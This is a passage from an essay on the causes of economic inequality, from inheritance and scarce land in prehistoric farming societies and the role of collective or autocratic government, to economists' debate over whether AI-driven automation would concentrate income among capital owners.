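The multiplier grows slowly with β at first and then very fast. It is 2.3 when β is 0.75, about 10 when β is 0.95, and about 50 when β is 0.99. A β of 0.9 would be high even today. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* reports correlations between the incomes of parents and children of 0.15 to 0.65 across countries, and some estimates of 0.70 to 0.75 for wealth over five generations.

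When β reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, because nothing pulls families back towards the average and inequality never settles. Each generation adds S to the variance, so households that started out equal would have a variance of 10S after ten generations and 20S after twenty. Above 1, advantages grow by themselves. With β at 1.1, children of parents with twice the typical wealth could expect 2.14 times the typical amount, and grandchildren 2.31 times. Bowles and Fochesato call this runaway inequality and connect it with poverty traps. It could arise, at least over some range of wealth, if large holdings earn higher returns, if only the rich can borrow, or if wealth buys political power that brings in more wealth. Livestock is an example. *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* notes that herds can grow exponentially in good conditions, so families with many animals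 can pull ahead of families with few.

If β is below 1, inequality can last even though the same families do not stay rich. When β is 0.605, most of a family's advantage disappears within two generations, while luck makes other families rich.

Inheritance alone cannot explain the rise in inequality that came with land-limited farming. In the table, moving from the hoe farmers' β to that of plough farmers and herders raises the Gini only from 0.28 to 0.34, while the average in the archaeological data rises from 0.355 to 0.577. Bowles and Fochesato attribute 35 per cent of that increase to stronger inheritance, 52 per cent to larger shocks and 13 per cent to the two acting together. Larger shocks are plausible, because plough farmers relied on fewer crops, lived closer together and shared less food with neighbours. But nobody has measured prehistoric shocks. Bowles and Fochesato infer their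 size from the inequality that inheritance doesn't explain, so the 52 per cent could include other causes, such as force.

### The evidence from western Eurasia

Bowles and Fochesato compare the theory with 185 estimates of wealth inequality, dating from the end of the Old Stone Age to the Roman Empire. When they group most of the farming societies by technology and government, the average Gini rises at each step, from labour-limited to land-limited communities without a state, then to proto-states, then to slave states. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these three increases.

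Lasting high inequality appeared at least four thousand years after farming began. This delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that farming produced a surplus, which produced an elite. Bowles and Fochesato doubt that early farming created much surplus. Cultivation probably yielded no more calories per hour of work than foraging did, and the first farmers tended to be smaller and less healthy than the foragers they replaced. The delay is also hard to reconcile with the argument by Mayshar and colleagues that cereals gave rise to elites because they were easy to confiscate. People in the region had grown cereals for more than five thousand years before the first proto-states appeared.

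The evidence that the plough itself raised inequality is thinner than the averages suggest. It depends on just 16 estimates for land-limited communities without a state, because in the later groups rulers or slavery could also have raised inequality. At least six of the 16 estimates come from places in Bulgaria that depended on salt or copper rather than ploughing. Five more are successive phases of one village in Cyprus, Marki Alonia, where archaeologists found little sign of major status differences. These cases are better evidence for the general claim about resources that people can own than for the specific claim about ploughs.

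Most land-limited communities are later than most labour-limited ones, so something else that changed over time could have made them more unequal. When Bowles and Fochesato allow for a time trend, about two-thirds of the difference in inequality remains. Between 5100 and 3900 BCE, when both kinds of economy existed, average inequality was 0.473 for 8 land-limited communities and 0.341 for 64 labour-limited ones. This gap is smaller than in the full data but still larger than chance would readily explain.

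Estimates from one valley in Thailand, spanning more than 2,500 years, provide a separate test. The average Gini is 0.326 for nine labour-limited sites and 0.458 for five land-limited ones. Inequality rose with the bronze trade, fell when people returned to rain-fed rice, and rose again when the monsoon weakened and farmers had to build irrigation. A steady trend over time cannot easily explain changes in both directions.

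Bowles and Fochesato also use recent small-scale societies to predict how much the shift to land-limited farming should have raised the Gini. They predict a rise of 0.242, close to the observed 0.222. But the relation they estimate from those societies is so uncertain that the same method could have predicted anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.51, so the match is weak confirmation.

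### The evidence from the rest of the world

*Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality* (Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory on a much larger scale, using the worldwide database of house sizes. The average Gini was 0.239 at 734 labour-limited sites and 0.394 at 442 land-limited sites. Both figures are lower than those of Bowles and Fochesato, partly because house sizes usually understate wealth inequality and the averages are not adjusted for this.

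| Region | Labour-limited sites | Average Gini | Land-limited sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13 | 0.261 | 2 | 0.543 |
| Asia | 212 | 0.247 | 53 | 0.417 |
| Europe | 191 | 0.237 | 194 | 0.349 |
| Oceania | 6 | 0.259 | 18 | 0.464 |
| North America | 276 | 0.231 | 2 | 0.376 |
| Mesoamerica | 1 | 0.278 | 154 | 0.423 |
| South America | 35 | 0.239 | 19 | 0.488 |

The difference has the same direction in every region, but several regions have almost no sites of one kind. Mesoamerica has only one labour-limited site, and Africa and North America have only two land-limited sites each. The comparisons within Asia, Europe and South America are therefore the most informative. The smaller dataset on storage space shows the same difference.

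There are exceptions within regions. In the Levant, the two kinds of site had similar Ginis, perhaps because the land-limited ones were small places that produced food for larger states. In Shandong, in eastern China, the somewhat more land-limited sites were no more unequal than the rest. Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus basin were large, land-limited cities with fairly equal housing. Bogaard and colleagues attribute this equality to collective government, in which no single ruler held most of the power.

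In land-limited places, inequality rose with the size of houses and settlements, but in labour-limited places it did not. Even in land-limited places, size accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in inequality, so two towns of the same size could differ greatly in how unequal they were.

In the Americas, land could become scarce even without ploughs, which farmers there had no animals to pull. They extended their farmland by building terraces, canals and drained fields, which took a lot of human labour. The Aztecs built raised fields in shallow lakes, and the Inka moved whole communities to places where the state wanted their labour. A family that could call on many helpers might improve more land than its neighbours and later acquire theirs through debt.

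Bogaard and colleagues conclude that land-limited farming was more stable when animals did part of the work. In the eastern hemisphere, the average Gini rose over the millennia after cultivation became common. In the western hemisphere, it rose and then fell as labour-limited farming returned in parts of the Andes and the Maya region. Labour-limited sites stayed near 0.25 in both hemispheres, so the averages changed mainly because the mix of economies changed, not because labour-limited farming gradually became more unequal. The comparison covers only two hemispheres, which also differed in crops, diseases and political history.

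### Did scarce land cause inequality?

The answer depends partly on how researchers classify a site as land-limited. For farms in western Eurasia, they can study the weeds that grew among the crops and the chemistry of preserved grain, which show how intensively people weeded and manured. Damage to cattle bones can show that the animals pulled heavy loads. None of this evidence depends on house size, so the classification does not simply restate the inequality it is meant to explain.

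Other evidence is less independent. In regions without draught animals, researchers look for large terraces and irrigation works, which a powerful ruler may have ordered. Mesopotamian and Greek texts about plough oxen come from the palaces and wealthy households that owned them. Researchers also classify some sites based on others in the same region and period. Part of the gap between the two groups could therefore reflect political power rather than scarce land.

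Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have proposed that political power came first, and that an elite forced foragers to settle and then took part of what they produced. Bowles and Fochesato object that early farmers still hunted, so they could have killed a would-be ruler from a distance. The dates at Tepe Gawra in northern Mesopotamia also count against the proposal, because the site was already unequal in about 4400 BCE, some four centuries before the first evidence of formal rulers there. However, the estimate of inequality comes from only 11 houses, and one site cannot settle the matter.

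Bowles and Fochesato acknowledge that they have no estimates for labour-limited economies under a state, which would help separate the effects of government from those of technology. The worldwide data come closer to allowing this comparison, because they include labour-limited societies with several levels of settlement, from villages up to a dominant centre, such as medieval Zimbabwe and Cahokia, near modern St Louis. The average housing Gini was only 0.213 at the 29 labour-limited sites in four-level hierarchies, compared with 0.485 at 61 land-limited sites in hierarchies with the same number of levels. Political hierarchy without scarce land apparently did not make housing very unequal. But a hierarchy of settlements does not prove there was a state, and land-limited sites in six-level hierarchies averaged only 0.366. In the Andes, the Chimú and Inka states seized and extended irrigation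 and terraces, so political power helped create the land-limited economy there. Bogaard and colleagues accept that scarce land and inequality could have developed together.

Land may also have become scarce because the population grew. Dow and Reed (2023), in *The economics of early inequality*, imagine a region with good and poor valleys. While few people live there, anyone can move to a better valley, and people spread out until all eat about equally well. Once a valley has enough residents to drive newcomers away, they close it. Those who are shut out crowd onto the remaining open land, where food per person falls. Eventually they will accept so little for their work that the residents of the best valleys gain by letting them in as workers or tenants.

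In this model, better technology eventually makes the poor poorer. It raises food production, the population grows, and residents can then keep outsiders out of more valleys. Land becomes scarce even without the plough, and inequality appears between communities before it appears within them. Dow and Reed find some support for this on Santa Rosa Island, off California. Skeletons there show that health worsened and men became shorter between about 2,200 and 1,000 years ago, a decline that began well before chiefdoms appeared. A poorer climate for fishing could also have contributed. The house-size averages cannot test the predicted sequence of inequality because they miss differences between settlements.

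Dow and Reed agree with Bowles and his colleagues that control of scarce land creates inequality, but disagree with them about what made the land scarce and who owned it. In Dow and Reed's model, groups hold land together, and a person inherits membership of the group rather than a field. β between parents and children could then be low despite a lasting division between landholding groups and everyone else, which the inheritance model would not capture.

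Farming was not necessary for inequality, because some foraging societies were unequal too. On the Pacific Northwest Coast of North America, some fishing societies had marked class divisions. The Chumash of California's Channel Islands had developed hereditary chiefs by about 1300 CE. They made shell beads and traded them for food across forty kilometres of open sea. This trade required large plank canoes that ordinary families could not afford, and the small group who owned them became the elite. These societies fit the theory if the scarce resource was a good fishing place or a canoe. But they are missing from the inheritance data because they no longer exist in a form that researchers could study, so the low figures for foragers come mainly from the more equal societies.

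The theory can explain such cases because "land-limited" covers any material wealth that people can own. That breadth is also a weakness, since a researcher who already knows that a society was unequal can usually find something valuable that its elite owned. A fairer test would choose societies by their resources and then check how unequal they were. Bowles and Fochesato report an average Gini of 0.335 for settled foragers in the Americas, most of whom fished at concentrated, defensible sites. If the theory is right, they should have been more unequal than hoe farmers, but the hoe farmers of western Eurasia averaged 0.355. Houses and grave goods may not reflect rights over fishing places or people. If they do, a scarce resource that people could own was not always enough to make a society highly unequal.

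## The view that government and custom decide

Settled foragers stayed fairly equal despite their rich fishing places, possibly because other people did not let a would-be owner keep what he took. The archaeologist Gary Feinman and the anthropologists Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher offer a similar explanation for much larger societies. In their view, better technology and larger populations raise the level of inequality that is possible, while customs and governments determine how much of it occurs. The Independent Media Institute's *Archaeology Can Now Tell Us How People Have Muffled and Challenged Economic Inequality* reports that the gap between the most equal and the most unequal settlements widened over time within most regions. This fits their view, since some places stayed equal while others did not.

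A levelling institution is a custom, law or form of government that keeps wealth differences from arising or lasting. In the inheritance model, a custom can level wealth by making luck matter less or by lowering β, the transmission of wealth from parents to children. It can also stop rich people from using their wealth to gain power.

### Customs in small societies

Many hunter-gatherers share a large animal or a find of honey with the whole camp, but keep plant foods and other small items for their own family. A hunter's good luck then feeds everyone a little better instead of enriching one household. If sharing halved the standard deviation of the shocks from 0.5 to 0.25, with β at 0.476, the long-run Gini would fall from 0.31 to 0.16. Sharing also gives people less reason to save, because neighbours have a claim on whatever a family stores. Bowles and Fochesato suggest that such norms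 may have discouraged farming and storage even where both would have been worthwhile, so custom and technology could each shape the other.

Rich families can also use their wealth to attract followers who help them get more. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people in small societies prevented this by acting together against anyone who tried to dominate them. They ridiculed him, ignored his orders, moved away from him or, in extreme cases, killed him. Boehm attributed equality among both hunters and early farmers to "constant vigilance and sometimes very harsh sanctioning". His evidence comes from societies that anthropologists could observe, because ridicule leaves no archaeological trace.

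Storage does leave archaeological traces. At Jerf el Ahmar, on the Middle Euphrates, people stored their wild cereals in communal underground buildings, so a household could not hold back its share of a good harvest or lend it to a hungry neighbour on hard terms. The wealth Gini there was only 0.158 in about 9000 BCE. The last communal building had no room for storage, and over the following centuries households in the region began to keep and cook their own food. In early Neolithic Greece, people often cooked in the open between houses, where neighbours could see the food and press for a share. Later they moved their hearths indoors.

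Private storage made inequality possible but not certain. Mammoth hunters on the Russian Plain first used a central pit that everyone could reach and later dug pits beside each dwelling. At Dobranichevka, one of the later sites, households still had fairly equal amounts of storage. At Mezin, another later site, six of the eight pits lay close to a single dwelling, which also contained art and fossil shells from 800 kilometres away. If the village had no other pits, one household controlled 96 per cent of its storage. This inequality did not last, and people on the plain later lived in smaller, more mobile groups.

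Burial customs could make it harder for a family to claim inherited rank. The Natufians, who harvested wild cereals in the Levant before farming began, at first buried some of their dead with ornaments. Later they wore more ornaments but put almost none in graves. They and the early farmers who followed also removed skulls from graves and often buried them again together. The archaeologist Ian Kuijt interprets these customs as rules that emphasised shared ancestors and limited the growth of private authority. But plain graves would not have taken property from the living, and heirs may have kept the ornaments. Plain graves are therefore better evidence that people disapproved of displaying wealth than that they had little of it.

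Destroying property prevents inheritance more directly. At Neolithic Çatalhöyük, only 30 per cent of households had a large millstone, and one elaborate dwelling, Building 77, held two-thirds of them. Such a stone could last for a century or more, and people brought some of the boulders used to make them from 35 kilometres away. Yet when residents abandoned a house, they deliberately broke its millstones long before the stones wore out. Building 77 burned at a very high temperature with its tools and stores still inside. Some archaeologists think people burned such houses to level wealth, but the fires may have been accidents.

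Destroying wealth at feasts can reduce inequality, but it can also make rich people richer. Lavish funeral feasts can use up much of what children would have inherited. On the Indonesian island of Sumba, however, owners of large buffalo herds can borrow more animals on good terms and slaughter them at feasts. The feasts increase their political power, which brings them more wealth.

Rules about heirs can limit how much wealth passes from parents to children without destroying any of it. Among 83 hoe-farming societies in a standard anthropological sample, more than two-thirds had no inheritance from parents to their own children. Land or other property often returned to the lineage, a group who trace their descent from a common ancestor. A rich man's fields then went to many relatives, and his own children gained only as members of the group. This helps explain why β is close to zero among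 the hoe farmers whom anthropologists have studied. Lineages can still differ greatly in wealth, so the custom reduces inequality between lineages much less than inequality within them.

### How equal was Çatalhöyük?

The archaeologist Ian Hodder calls some Neolithic communities "aggressively egalitarian" because people seem to have worked to stay equal. Çatalhöyük is his main example. Besides breaking millstones, its people displayed the heads and horns of wild cattle in large rooms where they probably held feasts for guests from other households. Teeth from burials under the floors show that people who shared a burial place were hardly more closely related than others. Hodder suggests that families gave up children soon after birth to be raised in other houses, which would have made it hard for a family to build up a fortune.

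*But some were more equal than others* reports more inequality. Neighbouring houses of about the same date differed greatly in food-grinding capacity, decoration and the number of people buried beneath them. Storage space varied less, though still more than in most comparable farming communities. The researchers conclude that economic differences were "significant and socially managed". Residents apparently tolerated large differences in some kinds of property and limited them in others.

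The customs did not keep inequality low indefinitely. In 6650 BCE the Gini based on house size was only 0.206. As households began keeping their own sheep and later cattle, it more than doubled, averaging 0.499 for the period from 6475 to 6150 BCE. Even then, Çatalhöyük remained less unequal than the later proto-states. But the plain around it had plenty of spare land, which would also keep inequality down according to the theory of scarce resources. Evidence from the site therefore cannot show whether its customs would have limited inequality if land had been scarce.

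Bowles and Fochesato used a computer simulation to test whether such customs could explain the early record. Each generation had 600 people, in groups of about 20, and social norms changed along with wealth. Inequality was low over the long run, but the Gini sometimes rose above 0.5 for a while. This resembles the rare, short-lived inequality at places such as Mezin. The simulation shows that levelling customs could have produced this pattern, but other causes might have too.

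### Collective and autocratic government

People in a large city cannot watch one another as closely as villagers can, so a lot depends on who governs. Archaeologists call a government collective when many people or several institutions share power, and autocratic when a single ruler or a small circle holds it. Both kinds can have officials, taxes and several levels of authority.

In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman, Quequezana, Green and colleagues (2025) tested how much government affects inequality, using 47,019 houses at 1,176 sites from the worldwide database of house sizes. They first examined whether inequality increased with political hierarchy. Regional experts counted the levels of settlement in each polity, or self-governing political unit, from one, where all settlements had equal rank, to six in Roman England.

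Hierarchy accounted for only 16% of the variation in Ginis across all sites (r² = 0.16). The most unequal places were in polities with three or more levels, but so were many fairly equal ones. Similarly, polities with larger populations could become more unequal, but many did not.

The experts also scored each government's political economy, leadership and architecture. They gave each feature 0 if it looked autocratic, 1 if it looked collective and 0.5 if the evidence was unclear. Feinman and colleagues reversed the total, so that 0 stood for the most collective government and 3 for the most autocratic. They then added this score to the number of levels and called the result "hierarchical clout". With four levels, a fully autocratic government scores 7 and a fully collective one scores 4.

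| Sites | r² for levels of hierarchy | r² for hierarchy and autocracy combined |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 0.16 | Little change |
| Highest-ranking settlements in their polities | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Sites with at least 50 measured houses | 0.27 | 0.42 |

At sites with at least 100 measured houses, the combined score accounted for half of the variation. Larger samples give more accurate Ginis, so these sites may show the relationship most clearly. But there are few of them, and most are probably large settlements, where rulers had the most to take.

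The most direct comparison is between the chief cities of polities with at least three levels. Feinman and colleagues calculated a trend line for the autocratic cities, which gives the expected Gini for each number of levels. If government made no difference, about half of the 29 collectively governed cities should have been above this line, but only Xochicalco and Tenochtitlan, both in Mexico, were. The other 27 include Athens, Monte Albán in Mexico and Cahokia in North America, so the pattern is not limited to one culture or continent.

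### Mohenjo-daro, Teotihuacan and Tlaxcallan

Mohenjo-daro, in what is now Pakistan, had about 40,000 people at its peak. Yet archaeologists have found no palaces, rich tombs or statues of rulers there, according to The Past's *Mohenjo-daro*. National Geographic's *Did this ancient society thrive without elites?* gives the city's housing Gini as 0.44, compared with 0.71 for Ur in Mesopotamia and 0.67 for Ugarit in Syria. The archaeologist Adam Green told the magazine that 0.44 was higher than he would have expected.

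Green, Alam and Petrie (2026), in *Inequality declined in the Bronze Age city of Mohenjo-daro*, then looked at change over time, using houses excavated in the early twentieth century. In one neighbourhood, the Gini fell from 0.39 in about 2500 BCE to 0.23 in the city's latest levels. A Gini of 0.23 is typical of the earliest farming villages. Neighbours often live in similar houses, so the fall in one neighbourhood may not reflect the whole city. The cause is unknown. The Independent Media Institute's *Building Fairer Cities* (2026) suggests that residents may have had equal access to land and to fuel for making bricks, or that communities limited the size of houses. Only limits on house size would be a clear case of people deciding to restrain inequality.

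Teotihuacan, in central Mexico, had wide avenues and an open plaza where large crowds could gather for processions and dances. The Field Museum's *New study shows democracy has deep global roots* (2026) contrasts it with the Maya city of Copán, where carved stones celebrated individual rulers. Teotihuacan's government remained relatively collective for centuries. Inequality in central Mexico rose after the city declined in about 600 CE, and the decline may have removed institutions that had kept inequality down. The collapse of a large state therefore does not always make a region more equal.

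Tlaxcallan, a rival of the Aztecs, flourished between about 1250 and 1519 CE, and its excavators describe it as a republic. Tlaxcallan and Teotihuacan both had housing Ginis below 0.40, although Bogaard and colleagues classify both cities as land-limited. Fargher, Blanton and a colleague studied Mexican highland states from Tlaxcallan's period and concluded that rulers found it harder to concentrate power where they depended on local taxes than where they collected tribute from other states.

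Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, was one of the two exceptions among the 29 cities. The experts classified its government as collective, but its houses were very unequal, and Alfani (2023) estimates high income inequality for the empire as a whole. Tribute from conquered provinces may explain how the two coexisted, since an elite can share power among its own members while living largely on the work of people who have no part in the government.

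### Where governments got their revenue

Rulers can collect external revenue, such as tribute, booty, tolls on trade routes and income from mines and royal estates, without relying on the labour of their own population. Internal revenue comes from taxes on local harvests, market fees and compulsory labour by residents.

Suppose one ruler gets nine-tenths of his revenue from local farmers, while another gets nine-tenths from a silver mine and the rest from farmers. If half the farmers leave or hide their grain, the first ruler loses 45 per cent of his income and the second loses 5 per cent. The first has a strong reason to bargain with the farmers, provide what they want and accept limits on his power. He also needs competent officials to collect taxes from thousands of households. The second mainly needs loyal guards, so he can appoint relatives and allies.

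In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 40 cases from 31 polities in Europe, Asia and the Americas. For each case, experts answered 27 questions about how concentrated power was and how far ordinary people could take part in government. The questions included whether decisions were made in a palace or a council hall, who succeeded a ruler, and whether public art glorified a dynasty. The answers produced an autocracy score from 0 to 6.

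| Factor | Share of the variation in autocracy it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Reliance on external revenue | 54% |
| Housing Gini (20 cases) | 39% |
| Levels of hierarchy | 17% |
| Population | 11% |
| Time since farming began | 5% |

Spectacular rituals, such as the human sacrifices at royal burials in Anyang in China, accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, slightly more than revenue did, although the Independent Media Institute's *Vicious Cycles* (2026) describes revenue as by far the strongest association. Revenue remains the more plausible cause, because rulers probably held such rituals at least partly to display power they already had. The 5 per cent for farming is small enough to be due to chance.

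The larger housing study supports the same conclusion. Its most unequal cities were mainly in Southwest Asia, Europe and South America, where rulers could control both herds and metals. Mesoamerica had no metalworking until about 600 to 700 CE, and some of its main cities had higher Ginis after that. Kanesh, a city in what is now Turkey that depended heavily on long-distance trade, had a Gini above 0.70. The form of government was also related to population among collectively governed centres, but not among autocratic ones. Feinman and colleagues infer that collective governments needed many workers and invested in services that attracted them, while autocratic rulers could spend more on their own houses.

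They argue that metals, herds and trade routes helped rulers accumulate wealth where institutions already failed to restrain them, not that these resources caused inequality by themselves. A mine controlled by a council could pay for public works. Revenue can also change institutions, because a ruler who captures a mine can use the income to weaken the council.

### Problems with the evidence

Some of the evidence for autocracy overlaps with the evidence for inequality. Two of the 27 questions in the 2026 study compare the size of the palace with the size of ordinary houses, so a huge palace raises the autocracy score and may also raise the housing Gini. Concentration of power, the part of the score that includes the palace questions, accounts for 52 per cent of the variation in housing Ginis, compared with 5 per cent for popular participation, which has no palace questions. Feinman and colleagues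 suggest that concentrated power affects inequality more directly than participation does, but the overlap could also explain the difference. The experts who scored the housing database also used architecture as one of three features.

The link between autocracy and external revenue does not depend on comparing houses. But the same experts judged both autocracy and revenue, and many of them knew the theory under test. Seven of the 40 cases are successive periods of Rome, so the cases are not fully independent.

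Autocratic sites are also scarce, making up only 80 of the 643 highest-ranking settlements with a score for government. The other 563 were collective, and most of those were in small polities with one or two levels, where rulers had little opportunity to grow rich. The comparison with the 29 large collective cities is therefore more informative than the overall averages, although it depends on a trend line from a small number of autocratic cities.

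House size may also exaggerate inequality in some societies with autocratic reputations. Hutson, in *Uncorrelated Inequalities*, studied six kinds of property at 113 household compounds in the Maya city of Chunchucmil. The Ginis for each kind ranged from 0.465 to 0.725 and averaged 0.556. But households with large buildings did not necessarily have much obsidian or fine pottery. When Hutson scaled the six measures and added them for each household, the Gini was only 0.357. In Tikal, another Maya city, several forms of wealth were correlated, so the amount by which house size exaggerates inequality can vary even between neighbouring autocratic societies.

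Bogaard and colleagues, who used the same housing database, found "no pervasive effect globally" when they compared collective with other governments. Among land-limited sites, collective ones were more equal in western Asia, South Asia, Europe and South America. In Mesoamerica and North America, they were either no different or less equal. This fits poorly with Feinman's view, because Mesoamerica supplies several of its best examples and the scoring system came from an earlier study of that region. Both results can be true, since Feinman and colleagues found the clearest effect in chief cities, while Bogaard and colleagues also included smaller places. But together they imply that collective government in a capital did not reliably make the rest of a polity more equal.

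Other researchers on the project give more weight to material causes, as Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues do in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production and settlement hierarchies* (2025). *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* offers Feinman some support, because it found that larger settlements were more unequal only if they were major centres of politically complex states. This suggests that size alone was not enough. However, political complexity is not the same as autocracy, and complex states were also more likely to be land-limited.

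Equality may also have produced shared government. A would-be ruler has to win his neighbours' consent when no family can afford guards or many dependants, but if a few families are already rich, they can buy support and take over the offices of government. The archaeologist Henry Wright concluded that in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica, societies with distinct classes had flourished for centuries before they formed states. Strong rulers cannot have created the first large inequalities there, though they may have made them last. Feinman and colleagues themselves describe external revenue, concentrated power and inequality as parts of a feedback loop.

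The theory of scarce resources can explain some of the same facts, because it predicts more inequality wherever mines and herds matter, whoever rules. Changes within one region can help separate the explanations. Inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended in about 410 CE and rose in central Mexico after Teotihuacan declined. Feinman's view would predict both changes if Roman rule had favoured a wealthy elite and Teotihuacan's government had restrained one. But both collapses also disrupted trade and changed where people lived. A better test would be a city whose government changed while its economy and population stayed much the same.

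## Two views of what AI does to owners and workers

In every society described so far, people had to do the work. Free farmers worked for themselves, enslavers forced others to work for them, and a ruler with a silver mine still needed miners. Transformative AI could end this dependence on human labor, and economists disagree about who would then receive the income.

Trammell and Patel (2025), an economist and a podcaster, make the starkest forecast in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that once machines can replace human labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments redistribute on a large scale. Their essay revises a theory from the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that wealth becomes more concentrated with each generation, because rich people save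 more of their income and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. As evidence of the higher returns, he pointed out that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones. Trammell and Patel think this theory is wrong about the past but will probably hold in an automated future.

### Why accumulating capital has helped workers

Until now, machines have needed people to run them, so a workshop with ten carpenters gains little from an eleventh hammer. When owners as a group accumulate capital, each unit earns less, while workers have more equipment to use and earn higher wages. The size of these effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labour in production. If σ is below 1, the return on capital falls so fast that owners' share of total income shrinks as they accumulate more,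 whereas their share grows if σ is above 1.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use the standard production function with a constant elasticity:

Y = A(αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is the weight of capital in production. If capital and labour are each paid what their last unit adds to output, the ratio of capital income to labour income is

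[α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose owners receive 40 per cent of income, a ratio of 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.067 and the capital share to about 6 per cent. With σ at 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to 2.1 and the capital share to about 68 per cent. The same function gives the change in output, wages and returns.

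| σ | Capital share after the increase | Output per worker | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 0.02 times |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 0.25 times |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 0.59 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | 4.6 times | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In the first row, owners have ten times as much capital, but their total income falls to a quarter of what it was. In the third row, it rises almost sixfold. Wages do not fall in any row, so in this model adding capital does not by itself make workers poorer, even where it greatly reduces their share of income.

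Most evidence puts σ below 1 for past machines. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Autor and Kausik estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries combined, although the second estimate is imprecise enough to allow a value slightly above 1. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, as one would expect if labour limited production. If capital could have expanded production without more workers, better technology should have made growth accelerate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

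Piketty relied mainly on Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since. With σ below 1, the capital share should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the pattern reverses after correcting for depreciation and prices and excluding housing. Two countries in one unusual period are weak evidence against so many other estimates. But none of those estimates comes from an economy in which machines could produce without human workers.

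### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work and even be well paid. But using more robots would no longer require more workers, so σ would rise above 1 and the share of income going to owners would approach 100 per cent.

Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all kinds of wealth became equally productive, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce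 robots or computers. Company shares would gain more. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded stock, while the bottom half own 1 per cent.

They suggest an income Gini of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest modern figure they know of is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014, close to the 0.637 that Milanovic and colleagues calculated for Chile in 1861. Subsistence needs don't rule out 0.95 in a rich economy, where the inequality ceiling is already above 0.98.

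Inequality could keep rising from that level if the largest fortunes also grew fastest. If one family's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than another's, with continuous compounding, the ratio between them increases by a factor of e^(0.02 × 100), or about 7.4, in a century. A family that started ten times as rich would end up 74 times as rich. In the past, wages gave poorer families a way to start again and catch up. Without wages, nothing in the model narrows the gap. In the inheritance model that Bowles and Fochesato use, this happens when β is 1 or more, and inequality never reaches a stable level.

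Trammell and Patel give several reasons the gap in growth rates might last. Rich people have tended to save more. Some investments have fixed costs that only large investors can afford, and many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Until now, founders without inherited money have displaced some old fortunes, but if AI systems start the new companies, the profits will go to whoever owns the AI.

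Inheritance would then largely determine who is rich. People now save from their wages when young and spend those savings in retirement. Without significant wages, their wealth would depend on how much their parents had and passed on. A family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back, so owners would have a strong reason to use trusts that keep their heirs from spending the capital. The same would apply to countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive, but once production no longer needs those workers, each country's income would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

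This part of the argument is more speculative than the part about σ. A two-point gap is only an example, and the evidence on saving comes from societies where most people live on wages. Trammell has also become less worried about private companies. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he said that private firms made up well under 20 per cent of the value of sizeable American companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon.

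### Whether capital can keep growing

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but argues that this is far from raising it to 100 per cent. With σ above 1 but finite, labour's share approaches zero only if capital per worker grows without limit. That growth continues only if another machine is always worth building, however many already exist. Each machine's return has to cover depreciation, the value that machines lose each year, plus the return savers need to make waiting worthwhile, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year.

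The function above shows how accumulation could stop. With σ at 2 and an initial capital share of 40 per cent, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below 40 per cent of its starting level. Suppose a machine at first earns 15 per cent of its cost each year, so its return never falls below 6 per cent. If machines lose 5 per cent of their value each year and savers require a 3 per cent return after that loss, people stop adding capital when the return falls to 8 per cent. By then, capital per worker has grown about twentyfold and the capital share has risen to 75 per cent. Output per worker has grown nearly sixfold, so wages have more than doubled even though workers now get only a quarter of output.

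AI could keep the return permanently above 8 per cent. But Albrecht points out that the progress that makes machines better at replacing workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. He thinks AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value a year. Savers would then require 33 per cent in total, and in the example the initial return would have to exceed 82 per cent for capital to grow for ever.

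Trammell and Patel discuss returns as high as 100 per cent a year, which would exceed that threshold. There is also some evidence that AI hardware can keep its value. According to Patel, Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though Nvidia had since released better chips, because better AI models had made computing power more useful. But this is one product during a boom, so it is weak evidence about returns over a century.

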